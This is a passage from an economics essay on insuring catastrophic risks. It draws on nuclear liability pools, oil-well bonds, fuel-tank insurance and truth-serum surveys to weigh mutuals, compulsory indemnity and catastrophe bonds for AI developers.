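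The industry layer replaced a government guarantee. At first the law capped liability at $560 million, of which insurers covered $60 million and the government $500 million. Congress added the calls on reactor operators in 1975, and the private money outgrew the old limit in 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. No accident has yet been costly enough to trigger a call. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

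### One insurer for the first layer

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of insurers that each take a fixed share of every policy, sells all the private liability cover. It had 23 members in 2019, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each member is liable only for its own share, even if another fails to pay.

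Insurers formed the association in 1956 because the risk was too large for any one of them and they had no record of losses from which to calculate a premium. Its first policies offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the insurers see only one practical approach, which is to cover the whole industry over a long period so that later premiums help pay for earlier losses. The private layer therefore also settles up partly after a loss. American Nuclear Insurers, then under an earlier name, first refunded reserve premiums in the 1960s.

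This arrangement has been unusually steady. After Three Mile Island, the limit on cover rose from $140 million to $160 million and prices increased only modestly. Nuclear plants could still buy liability insurance in the mid-1980s, when many other American businesses could hardly get it at any price. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

### Who subsidises whom when every reactor owes the same?

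The call is the same for every reactor, regardless of how likely it is to have an accident or how many people live nearby. Safe reactors therefore subsidise risky ones, though the amounts are probably small because severe accidents are rare.

Suppose half the reactors have one chance in 100,000 each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and the other half have three chances in 100,000. The probabilities are illustrative, but the damage is realistic. According to the Congressional Research Service, media reports put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster above $90 billion. Over many years, the owner of each reactor would pay an average of about $315,000 a year in calls. A safe reactor's own accidents would account for half of that, and the other $158,000 would subsidize a risky reactor.

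The cap on liability is worth much more. Together the layers pay about $16.3 billion, which leaves almost $84 billion of damage that no owner has to cover. On average, this saves the owner of a safe reactor $840,000 a year and the owner of a risky one $2.5 million. Even the safe reactor's owner gains overall, at the expense of victims or, if Congress steps in, taxpayers. The benefit is smaller for an owner that could not have paid such damages anyway. If accidents never cost more than the cap, the cap is worth nothing, and owners of safe reactors lose from the scheme.

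Critics object that the cap subsidizes nuclear power. Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of compensation, while through ordinary lawsuits they might be compensated later or not at all.

The size of the cross-subsidy also depends on what the law counts as a reactor. Six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant count as a single reactor, so the plant would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the industry layer, so a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere. If that plant had an accident itself, the government would pay for damage above its private cover, up to a total of $560 million.

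When a large reactor closes and its owner obtains an exemption, the owners of the remaining reactors have to cover more of any loss. With 80 reactors instead of 95, the share for each would be $125 million of the $10 billion in the earlier example. The same effect protects Picard's pool, but here a rival insurer cannot cause it, because an owner cannot leave the scheme and keep its reactor running. Because owners have no such choice, the scheme's long life is not evidence that safe firms would choose to join one like it.

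### The utilities' own mutual

Nuclear plant owners insure their own property through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Since Three Mile Island, where the clean-up cost about $973 million, the regulator has required at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. NEIL is the only insurer that provides this cover.

NEIL relies much less on calls after a loss than the industry liability layer does. According to the credit-rating agency AM Best, NEIL aims to hold enough money to pay two losses at the full policy limit. If that ran short, it could stop paying dividends and charge each member up to ten times its annual premium. It has never needed to make such a call. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, which reduces the risk that they couldn't pay a call.

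NEIL's maximum call depends on the premium, so a member that pays a higher premium for being riskier also faces a larger call. This would reduce the cross-subsidy compared with an equal call on every reactor, as long as NEIL can tell which plants are riskier. Its nuclear engineers work with members to prevent losses, and the regulator inspects every plant. This gives NEIL far more information than the insurers in Picard's model have, and also helps to limit moral hazard.

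The utilities' mutual, NEIL, also carries part of the liability risk. In 2019, ANI passed 27.1% of the exposure under its liability policies to NEIL, so the plants' owners jointly backed more than a quarter of the private layer. ANI's members in turn reinsure some of NEIL's property risk.

### Shipowners' clubs

Shipowners have long insured liabilities through mutuals called protection and indemnity clubs. Picard describes how the clubs return premiums to members after good years and ask for more after bad ones. They are probably the clearest example of business insurance that settles up this way. The clubs have made calls for extra premiums, whereas the calls on reactors and NEIL's extra premiums remain untested.

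The reactor scheme is the closer comparison for a small group of firms facing very rare catastrophes, such as the AI developers for which Trout proposes a mutual. A member might pay nothing for decades and then owe a large sum for a competitor's accident, so the pool would depend on members still being willing and able to pay.

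## Does sharing the cost weaken the incentive to be safe?

So far each firm's risk has been fixed, at 1% a year for safe firms and 3% for risky ones. Real firms can lower their risk by spending money on safety, and how much they spend depends partly on how much of a loss they would bear themselves.

Suppose now that all firms start out alike, and that a firm spending *c* million dollars a year on care has an accident probability of

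*p*(*c*) = 0.03 × exp(−*c*/50).

A firm that spends nothing on safety has a 3% risk. Spending $55 million a year lowers the risk to 1%, and each additional million lowers it by less than the one before.

Let *L* be the loss from an accident, again $10 billion, and suppose *n* firms form a mutual. Each firm keeps a share *r* of any loss it causes, which insurers call a retention, and the *n* members split the rest equally. A firm's expected yearly cost is then

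*c* + [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*] × *p*(*c*)*L* + its slice of the other members' losses.

The firm's own care does not change the last term. It goes on spending until one more dollar of care saves it exactly one dollar, which happens when

−*p*′(*c*)*L* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*] = 1.

The first factor is how much one more dollar of care reduces the expected loss. The bracket is the fraction of that saving the firm receives, made up of its retention and its share of the pool.

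In this example, the first dollar spent on care cuts the expected loss by $6. An uninsured firm that can pay all its damages gets the whole saving, so it spends 50 × ln 6, or about $90 million, and its risk falls to 0.5%. In a five-firm mutual with no retention, a firm gets only a fifth of the saving, so it spends about $9 million and its risk is 2.5%. If each firm keeps 20% of its own losses and the mutual splits the rest equally, a firm bears 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 36% of its losses. It then spends about $38.5 million, and its risk is 1.4%.

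Larger mutuals weaken the incentive further. With six or more members and no retention, even the first dollar a firm spends on care saves it no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing. A firm also spends nothing on care in a compulsory pool that sells full cover at one price, because nothing it does changes what it pays.

The members of the mutual themselves lose money when they spend too little on care. With no retention, each of the five bears $259 million a year in care and shared losses. If each spent $90 million on care, that total would fall to $140 million. But if four firms kept to that level, the fifth could save about $40 million by cutting its spending to $9 million, and the members have good reason to monitor one another because each of the other four would then pay $40 million more.

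### Firms that cannot pay

The $90 million figure assumes that the firm could pay $10 billion in damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot pay the full damages they owe, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. If a firm has $4 billion in assets, an accident costs it $4 billion whether the harm is $4 billion or $10 billion, so it ignores the other $6 billion of a $10 billion harm when it decides how much to spend on care.

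| | Share of its own loss the firm bears | Yearly care, $ million | Accident risk | Care plus expected harm, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninsured, can pay in full | 100% | 90 | 0.5% | 140 |
| Uninsured, $4 billion in assets | 40% | 44 | 1.25% | 169 |
| Five-firm mutual, 20% retention | 36% | 38.5 | 1.4% | 177 |
| Five-firm mutual, no retention | 20% | 9 | 2.5% | 259 |

For a firm with $4 billion, joining the mutual with a 20% retention lowers spending on care by only about $5 million. That spending falls short of the $90 million ideal, but the firm would not spend $90 million outside the mutual either. A retention of 25% would eliminate the reduction, because the firm would then pay $2.5 billion of its own loss directly and $1.5 billion through the pool, which together are all it has.

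Trout argues from this comparison that insurance always creates some moral hazard, but can still reduce harm if firms were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer pushes them to take more. The reasons Trout gives for low care include limited assets, competitive pressure, overconfidence and the hope of a government bailout.

Insurance also increases what victims receive. If the uninsured firm causes a $10 billion accident, its victims get $4 billion at most. With a 1.25% chance of an accident each year, their uncompensated losses average at least $75 million a year. In the mutual with a 20% retention, accidents are slightly more likely, but victims are fully compensated because the firm pays $3.6 billion and the other four members pay $1.6 billion each.

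This is a reason to make insurance compulsory even when the insurer knows exactly how risky the firm is. At its present level of care, the firm's fair premium for full cover would be $125 million a year, but without insurance it would expect to pay only $50 million. The other $75 million would cover harm to victims that the firm wouldn't otherwise pay for, so a firm that cares only about its own costs won't buy full cover voluntarily.

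### Is it better to require insurance or assets?

A regulator could instead bar any firm that doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm it might do. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this rule with compulsory insurance. In the model, people differ in their assets and in what they gain from a dangerous activity, and each decides whether to take part and how much care to take. Those with too little money take part when their gain is smaller than the harm they can expect to do, and they take too little care.

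An asset requirement keeps out the poorest, who would take the least care, but also some whose gain is larger than the expected harm. The best asset requirement is therefore always lower than the full harm, because someone who can pay for nearly all of the harm already has almost the right incentives, and letting that person in does hardly any damage. An asset requirement also doesn't make those it admits take more care.

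Whether insurance improves on this depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose it can observe the $4 billion firm's care and adjust the premium to match. Full cover then costs the firm *p*(*c*) × $10 billion, which equals the expected harm, so the firm spends the ideal $90 million on care and pays a premium of $50 million a year. It can afford that premium even though it could not pay $10 billion after an accident. Shavell proves that when insurers observe care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement.

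If the insurer cannot observe how much care a firm takes, cover weakens the firm's incentive to be safe through the usual moral hazard, through the premium, or through both. The premium can have this effect even on a firm that an accident would bankrupt with or without cover, because paying it leaves the firm with fewer assets to lose.

How much this matters depends on the policy. Shavell studies a rule that lets a party count its own assets towards the required amount and insure only the shortfall. Under that rule, the firm with $4 billion would buy just over $6 billion of cover for about $77 million. It would still lose everything it owned after an accident, so its spending on care would fall only from $43.8 million to $42.8 million. A policy that paid the whole loss from the first dollar at a fixed price would also protect victims fully, but the firm would then spend nothing on care.

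When care cannot be observed, either an asset requirement or an insurance requirement can work better. In Shavell's example favouring asset requirements, people have assets of 20 or 50 and might do harm of 100. A precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. This reduces the expected loss of anyone with 50 at stake by 2.50, so an asset requirement of 50 admits only people who take care. An insurance requirement low enough to admit the poorer group lets in people who take no precaution. One high enough to exclude that group also forces the richer group to buy cover, and after paying the premium they have too little at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile. The example proves that asset requirements can work better, but it relies on the precaution's benefit exceeding its cost by just 0.01.

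The case for insurance is stronger for companies than for individuals, because a company can usually borrow against its future profits to pay the premium. Shavell concludes that full compulsory cover is desirable for firms when insurers can observe care and the victims are not the firm's own customers. The second condition matters because customers who understand the danger can already demand lower prices or safer products. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh rework the model for care that reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability, and find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity can be the best policy.

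### Oil wells in Texas

Some of the best evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from a 2001 Texas law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond against environmental damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses administrative records to study the law's effects. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. This let Boomhower compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms that did not yet need them.

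Many small firms left the industry when the rule came in. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left that year, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. Output at the smaller firms that remained fell by around 5%, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

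The environmental improvements were large. Departing firms left the state about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23% per lease. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled eruptions from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. With Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations by large drillers hardly changed, as the theory predicts for firms that could already pay for their damage.

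Part of the improvement came from bad firms leaving, not from firms becoming more careful. Shavell's model predicts both.

But a bond, unlike insurance, leaves the whole liability with the firm. Emerick (2025), in *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick*, given for an oil and gas industry group in New Mexico, explains that a company that pays out on a bond then seeks the money back from the firm. The Texas results therefore show that firms behave better when they can no longer escape their debts through bankruptcy, but not that they would behave equally well if others shared those debts.

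A bond also has to be large enough. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) reports that in 2019 the average bond on federal land was $2,122 a well, while restoring a site cost $71,000 on average. The federal government has since raised its minimum bonds but now proposes to return them to levels set in the 1950s and 1960s. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2025) counted nearly 8,900 wells with no solvent owner, more than two decades after the law.

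### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks are a closer example of shared losses. Since the late 1980s, American petrol stations have had to show that they can pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that provided this cover for a flat fee, typically about $100 a tank, and paid most of the cost from fuel taxes. A station with a new double-walled tank paid the same as one with a thirty-year-old bare steel tank.

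Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its stations had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| Leaks per 100 sites a year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
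| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became less common everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to replace old tanks. But Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did. Over eight years, that difference amounts to about 3,200 avoided leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

Private premiums gave owners a reason to reduce the risk of leaks. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The lower premiums on a double-walled tank were worth about $5,300 over thirty years, while the tank cost at most $3,000 extra. The insurer also raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak.

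The design separates moral hazard from adverse selection. Where there was a state fund, almost every station used it because it was so cheap, so Michigan's safe and risky stations had to switch together. Sites also closed at about the same rate in Michigan as in Illinois. Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks, but Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, since the fine for not reporting one was $11,000 a day and buyers usually tested a site before purchase.

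Michigan started with the most leaks and the oldest tanks, so it may have had more easy repairs to make. But its leak rate later fell below that of Illinois in most years, which catching up would not explain. The study's main limit is that it compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price, so it cannot show whether stations with private insurance took more care than uninsured ones would have. It does show that a compulsory pool with one price for everyone might lose the safety gains that come from pricing by risk.

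Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, argue against relying on fines alone, because small tank owners can declare bankruptcy and never pay them.

### Pollution insurance in China

Chinese studies are less encouraging, and their findings conflict. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared firms in places that adopted environmental liability insurance policies at different times. After adoption, firms put significantly less effort into treating polluted water, though the decline was smaller where regulators supervised firms strictly.

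A compulsory scheme in Shenzhen seems to have strengthened the incentive to be safe overall. The city required 1,066 companies in ten industries to buy pollution liability insurance, according to the Paulson Institute's *Shenzhen Establishes Pilot for Mandatory Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance*. *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China* (Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, 2024) compared electroplating and circuit-board makers with industries outside the mandate and with a neighbouring city that had no mandate. The mandate reduced environmental violations by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72%.

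Only about half of the firms bought the required insurance, and those that did committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that did not. Cassidy and colleagues attribute this more to moral hazard than to adverse selection, though they call the evidence suggestive. The published version, *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026), adds that uninsured firms cleaned up too, possibly because they expected to need insurance eventually and to pay more for it if they had a record of violations.

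If that explanation is right, most of the benefit came from the prospect of a premium based on past conduct, and having cover slightly reduced it. Chen and colleagues' result could then be due to policies that did not reward good conduct, but neither study tests this directly.

### How an insurer can restore the incentive

Raising the retention is the simplest remedy, and it requires no information about the firm's care. But it returns to the firm some of the risk it bought insurance to avoid, and raising the retention above what the firm owns has no further benefit. If the firm goes bankrupt before paying its retention, its victims are undercompensated unless the law makes the insurer pay them first and then seek repayment from the firm.

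A premium that falls as the firm takes more care can strengthen the incentive further. In the five-firm mutual with a 20% retention, each firm bears 36% of its own expected loss and the other four bear 64%. If the mutual charges each firm for half of the expected loss it imposes on the others, the firm bears 68%, spends about $70 million on care and has a risk of 0.7%. Charging for one-sixteenth of the loss it imposes on the others would be enough for the firm to take as much care as the uninsured firm with $4 billion. So the mutual's pricing can be crude and still leave the public no worse off than before, provided that the premium falls when the firm becomes safer.

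Insurers often adjust premiums to a customer's past claims, a practice called experience rating. This works for fuel tanks because several sites in every hundred leaked each year, but catastrophes are too rare for it. If the insurer raised the premium only after a catastrophe, the increase would act as a retention paid in instalments, and a bankrupt firm would never pay it. For rare disasters, the insurer has to look at smaller signs of danger. Firms in Shenzhen seem to have expected insurers to look at their violations in this way.

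Inspections, such as those of nuclear plants, give an insurer evidence before anything goes wrong. The insurer can also make precautions a condition of cover, but this is awkward to enforce in a compulsory scheme, because refusing a claim when the firm has broken the conditions deprives the victims of compensation. Refusing to renew the policy is a better threat, because a firm that cannot get insurance cannot legally operate. One tank insurer used this power when it declined to cover bare-steel systems from 1975. But a pool that must accept every firm, so that the risky ones stay in, cannot refuse to renew.

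### Do insurers use these tools?

Sceptics accept that insurers could make firms safer but doubt that they often do. According to Trout, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz collect cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, set prices too low to win market share, or encouraged customers to complete a checklist that protected them in court. A competitive insurer may gain little from inspecting firms thoroughly if a rival sells similar cover and asks fewer questions.

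Liability insurers also pay for the damages a court would award, not for all the harm done. Trout (2026) concedes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can therefore gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report might be used as evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout, who works for a company that helps insure AI risks, proposes disclosure rules and liability that doesn't require proof of fault, so that insurers can save money only by preventing harm.

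Trout's favourite precedents include workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though factories changed in many other ways over those years, so insurers deserve only part of the credit. Nuclear insurers also estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years.

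But an accurate average does not by itself reward care. If every reactor's premium is based on a risk of one in 400, an owner that makes its reactor safer saves nothing on premiums. Trout replies that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a firm's activity, and so discourage firms from doing too much of something dangerous. This is true, but such premiums do not encourage firms to take more care at any given scale.

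A single insurer for the whole industry would avoid some of these problems. No rival could draw firms away with laxer inspections, and the insurer would gain from safety research that helps every member. It would also avoid a problem that Chan (2026) identifies in *Risk Design*. When insurers compete, the one that offers the best help with prevention may attract the customers most likely to need it, so each has a reason to offer less. An insurer that covers more of the loss also keeps more of the savings from preventing it.

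If that insurer is a mutual, its inspectors work for the firms they inspect. Trout argues that a mutual is independent enough because no single policyholder controls its board. With only five members, its independence depends on whether four of them are willing to discipline the fifth. They have a financial reason to, since without a retention each of them loses about $40 million a year when the fifth cuts its safety spending. They would be less willing if all five expected to fail the same inspection.

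## Can firms be induced to reveal how risky they are?

The more an insurer knows about its customers' riskiness, the less it overcharges the safe ones. Take the industry with equal numbers of safe and risky firms, whose fair premiums are $100 million and $300 million. Suppose inspectors put a share *a* of each type in the right class, and every firm pays the average expected loss of its class. A safe firm then pays on average 400*a*(1 − *a*) million dollars more than its fair premium. The excess is $100 million if the inspectors are guessing, $64 million if they are right 80% of the time, and $19 million if they are right 95% of the time.

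Better information also makes a mandate less necessary. If inspectors classify firms correctly four times in five, firms in the safer class pay $140 million for cover. Going uninsured costs a safe firm $150 million, so the safe firms in that class would choose to buy cover. Information about how much care a firm takes is worth even more. In the earlier example, a fully insured firm spends nothing on safety if its premium is fixed, but $90 million a year if the premium reflects its actual risk.

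A menu of policies can make a firm reveal how risky it is, but only by limiting the cover that safe firms can buy. The alternatives use what other people know about the firm.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. An answer then earns an information score of

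log(*x*/*y*),

where *x* is the share of respondents who gave it and *y* is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half of the respondents choose. If they predicted 25% on average, the answer is surprisingly common and scores log 2, or 0.69. If they predicted 75%, it scores −0.41.

A second score penalises bad predictions. It is zero for a respondent who predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise. If the two scores have equal weight, they sum to zero across all respondents, so respondents in effect pay one another and the survey needs no outside money.

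Experts do best by answering honestly because their own evidence affects what they expect others to say. Suppose a regulator asks many experts whether a firm is safe or risky, and both are equally likely beforehand. 70% of the experts have seen signs of danger if the firm is risky, and 30% have if it is safe. An expert who has seen such signs puts a 70% probability on the firm being risky, and so expects 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of experts to answer "risky". An expert who has seen none expects 42%. If the firm is risky, 70% of the experts say so, but on average they predict only about 53%.

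| Information score of an expert who has seen signs of danger | If the firm is risky (70% likely) | If the firm is safe (30% likely) | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers "risky" | 0.28 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Answers "safe" | −0.43 | 0.28 | −0.22 |

Lying lowers this expert's score by 0.29 points on average if the others are honest. The regulator can calculate the scores without knowing the 70% and 30% figures.

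The proof in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) assumes that the other participants are honest. It also assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, are interchangeable, and receive evidence that is independent given the truth. The assumption of shared beliefs is doubtful here, because AI experts disagree widely about the dangers before they look at any particular company.

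The incentive also disappears if everyone already knows how the others will answer. If every expert knows that 70% will say "risky", they all predict 70%, both answers score zero, and lying does not lower an expert's score. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Prelec himself identified this limit.

Some experiments are encouraging. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of them invented. Some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. People who competed for $25 prizes based on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, and the effect was larger when they were also paid per item. But a few dollars is a much weaker temptation to lie than an AI company's fees would be.

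### Trout's compulsory indemnity programme

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the US government insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and use the truth serum to set the price. Every company that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and the estimate of how likely it is would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly.

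Most of the respondents would be independent experts with nothing at stake. Developers would also answer, since they hold much of the private information. Insurers and government agencies without conflicts of interest could answer too. A developer that had not answered the latest survey could not train a new frontier model. Trout expects the survey to cost less than inspections. It would also let developers reveal how dangerous their work is without disclosing the technical details.

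Developers would want to under-report their risk because high estimates raise their fees. Suppose the survey has 100 respondents, and a developer's fee rises by $2 million for each one who calls it risky. A risky developer that answers "safe" about itself saves $2 million and, in the example above, loses 0.29 points. To make honesty pay, each point has to be worth about $7 million.

Trout's first remedy is to raise the survey payments to about that level. At $7 million per point, an independent expert whose answer proved surprisingly uncommon could lose $3 million. The regulator could apply the high rate only to developers, but then the payments would no longer sum to zero.

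The other remedy is to ignore a developer's answer when setting its own fee. The developer then gains nothing by understating its own risk, though it may gain by exaggerating its rivals'. Five developers could still agree to call one another safe. Each would lie about the other four and save $8 million because they lied about it, so the regulator would again have to pay about $7 million a point to deter them. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and bar developers from polling the experts shortly before the survey, since polling would let them predict the answers without using their own evidence.

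The independent majority limits what five colluding developers can achieve, but it would not limit a larger group in the same way. If everybody answered "safe" and predicted that everybody would, each person would score zero, which is also the average score when everybody is honest. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) show in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* that respondents can also get the same scores as they would by answering honestly if they all swap one answer for another.

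A related method, peer prediction, scores each respondent against another chosen at random. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), it works with as few as three people, but the organiser must know their initial beliefs. It is also open to collusion. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates how large a group must be before its members can gain by lying together.

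However the survey's answers are scored, they can separate careful developers from careless ones only if the questions name each company. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on the answer would be the same for a careful and a careless developer that used the same amount. Yet Trout criticises on similar grounds the fees that the government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity, because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power and so could not reward other kinds of care.

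### Where the fees go

Trout recommends spending the fees on public programmes, including the safety research that developers need to reduce their risk. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money under a rule called Quadratic Financing. If developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives in total

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If five developers give $1 million each, the project receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. The government adds nothing to a $5 million contribution from a single developer. The rule favours research that many developers find useful but that each would otherwise leave the others to fund. It also gives developers a reason to support one another's projects just to attract public money, so this part of the scheme needs protection against collusion too.

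The scheme does not balance its budget as an insurance pool would. Suppose five developers pay fees equal to their expected losses, an average of $200 million a year each. If each also gives $50 million to a common project, the government's share is $1 billion, which uses up all the fees. Taxpayers would then have to pay for any disaster. If developers gave more, the government would have to find more money or reduce its share. Trout accepts that the programme can be seen as a tax on AI's expected harm. Spending the money on prevention makes sense for a disaster that would leave nobody to compensate, but after a $10 billion accident the victims would need the money that had gone to research.

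The pricing method is still unfinished. In a more recent call for research collaborators, Trout says the critical challenge for a federal backstop is forecasting these losses well enough to charge for them. Trout expects a solution to adapt prediction markets or peer prediction.

### Bets on what other firms report

A regulator that knows how firms' risks are related can use one firm's report to test another's. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) showed that a seller can use what bidders know about each other to earn as much as if it knew what each was willing to pay. Weaver and Prelec group the truth serum with such methods, though it does not require the organiser to know how people's answers are related.

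Suppose two firms are each equally likely to be safe or risky, and there is a 60% chance that they are the same type, perhaps because they use similar methods. A firm that reports being risky pays its fair premium of $300 million. A firm that reports being safe pays $100 million and must also accept a bet. The firm wins $400 million if the other firm reports being safe, and loses $600 million if the other reports being risky.

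The bet is fair for a safe firm, since 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 600 = 0. A risky firm that claims to be safe has only a 40% chance of winning, so it loses 0.6 × 600 − 0.4 × 400 = $200 million on average. This cancels the $200 million it saved on the premium. Each type ends up paying its fair premium, so safe firms no longer subsidize risky ones.

According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), even a tiny correlation is typically enough to remove nearly all the gain from private information. But a weaker correlation requires a larger bet. The last column below assumes, as before, that a firm's burden of risk is proportional to the variance of what it may have to pay.

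| Chance that the two firms are the same type | A safe firm wins | A safe firm loses | Its burden of risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | $400 million | $600 million | $12 million |
| 55% | $900 million | $1.1 billion | $50 million |
| 51% | $4.9 billion | $5.1 billion | $1.26 billion |

In the last case, a safe firm would much rather pay the $100 million cross-subsidy. A firm with $4 billion in assets could not pay its losses either, so the threat of those losses would do less to deter a risky firm of that size from lying. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) lists risk aversion, limited liability, collusion and competition among the known reasons why the result may fail.

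Collusion is especially easy when there are only two firms. If both are risky and both report being safe, each wins its bet and receives $300 million after paying its premium, instead of paying $300 million. They do not need an agreement, because a firm that expects the other to report being safe does best by reporting the same. With a handful of firms, the regulator can base each bet on several reports, but the firms still know one another well.

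The regulator also has to know the correlation precisely, and *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) describes this requirement as a common criticism of the method. If the regulator sets the bet for 60% and the true figure is 51%, a safe firm loses $90 million on average. A risky firm that claims to be safe loses $110 million, which is less than it saves on the premium, so it lies. With almost no catastrophes on record, a regulator could hardly tell whether the true figure was 60% or 51%.

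The bets in the example sum to zero only on average, and if both firms are safe, the scheme has to pay out $800 million. *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products* (2020) states a later version of the theorem, due to Grigory Kosenok and Sergei Severinov, in which the payments balance every time and everyone expects to gain by joining. This version requires a further condition on beliefs and doesn't solve the problem of firms' limited assets.

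### What a catastrophe bond's price reveals

Investors with money at stake might give better estimates of developers' risks than a survey would. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds, mostly against natural disasters, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the money goes towards paying for the damage and the investors lose it.

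The contract has to define the event, or trigger, that releases the money. A court's award of damages is an accurate trigger but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system autonomously gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money faster but might not correspond to real harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids disputes about who was responsible, but nobody could learn anything about any one developer from the contract's price, and each developer would have less incentive to be safe.

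AI Frontiers calculates the coupon as the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss, which rewards investors for taking the risk. With an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10% to 14% of the sum insured. At that rate, $10 billion of cover would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, at least five times the $200 million that a balanced pool would charge on average. AI Frontiers expects the first bonds to be far smaller, with five developers together paying about $50 million a year for $350 million to $500 million of cover.

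A coupon does not reveal how likely investors think the catastrophe is. A 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, or 4% and a multiple of 2. Investors would also demand extra because an AI catastrophe would probably lower AI share prices too. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk may be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not understand the risk or disliked the trigger.

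The difference between two developers' coupons is more informative if their bonds have the same trigger and investors apply the same multiple. At a multiple of 5, a developer with a 1% risk pays a 6% coupon and one with a 3% risk pays 18%. A related proposal for AI risk bonds would let each developer write its own trigger, which would make such comparisons harder. A developer that asked for an unusually broad trigger might also be the dangerous one, because of adverse selection.

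Investors can price only what they know, and a developer can hide the same evidence from them as from an insurer. AI Frontiers would therefore require disclosure and outside audits, and add a surcharge to each bond's coupon based on an independent safety index. The price would then largely reflect information already in the index.

### Compulsory data calls

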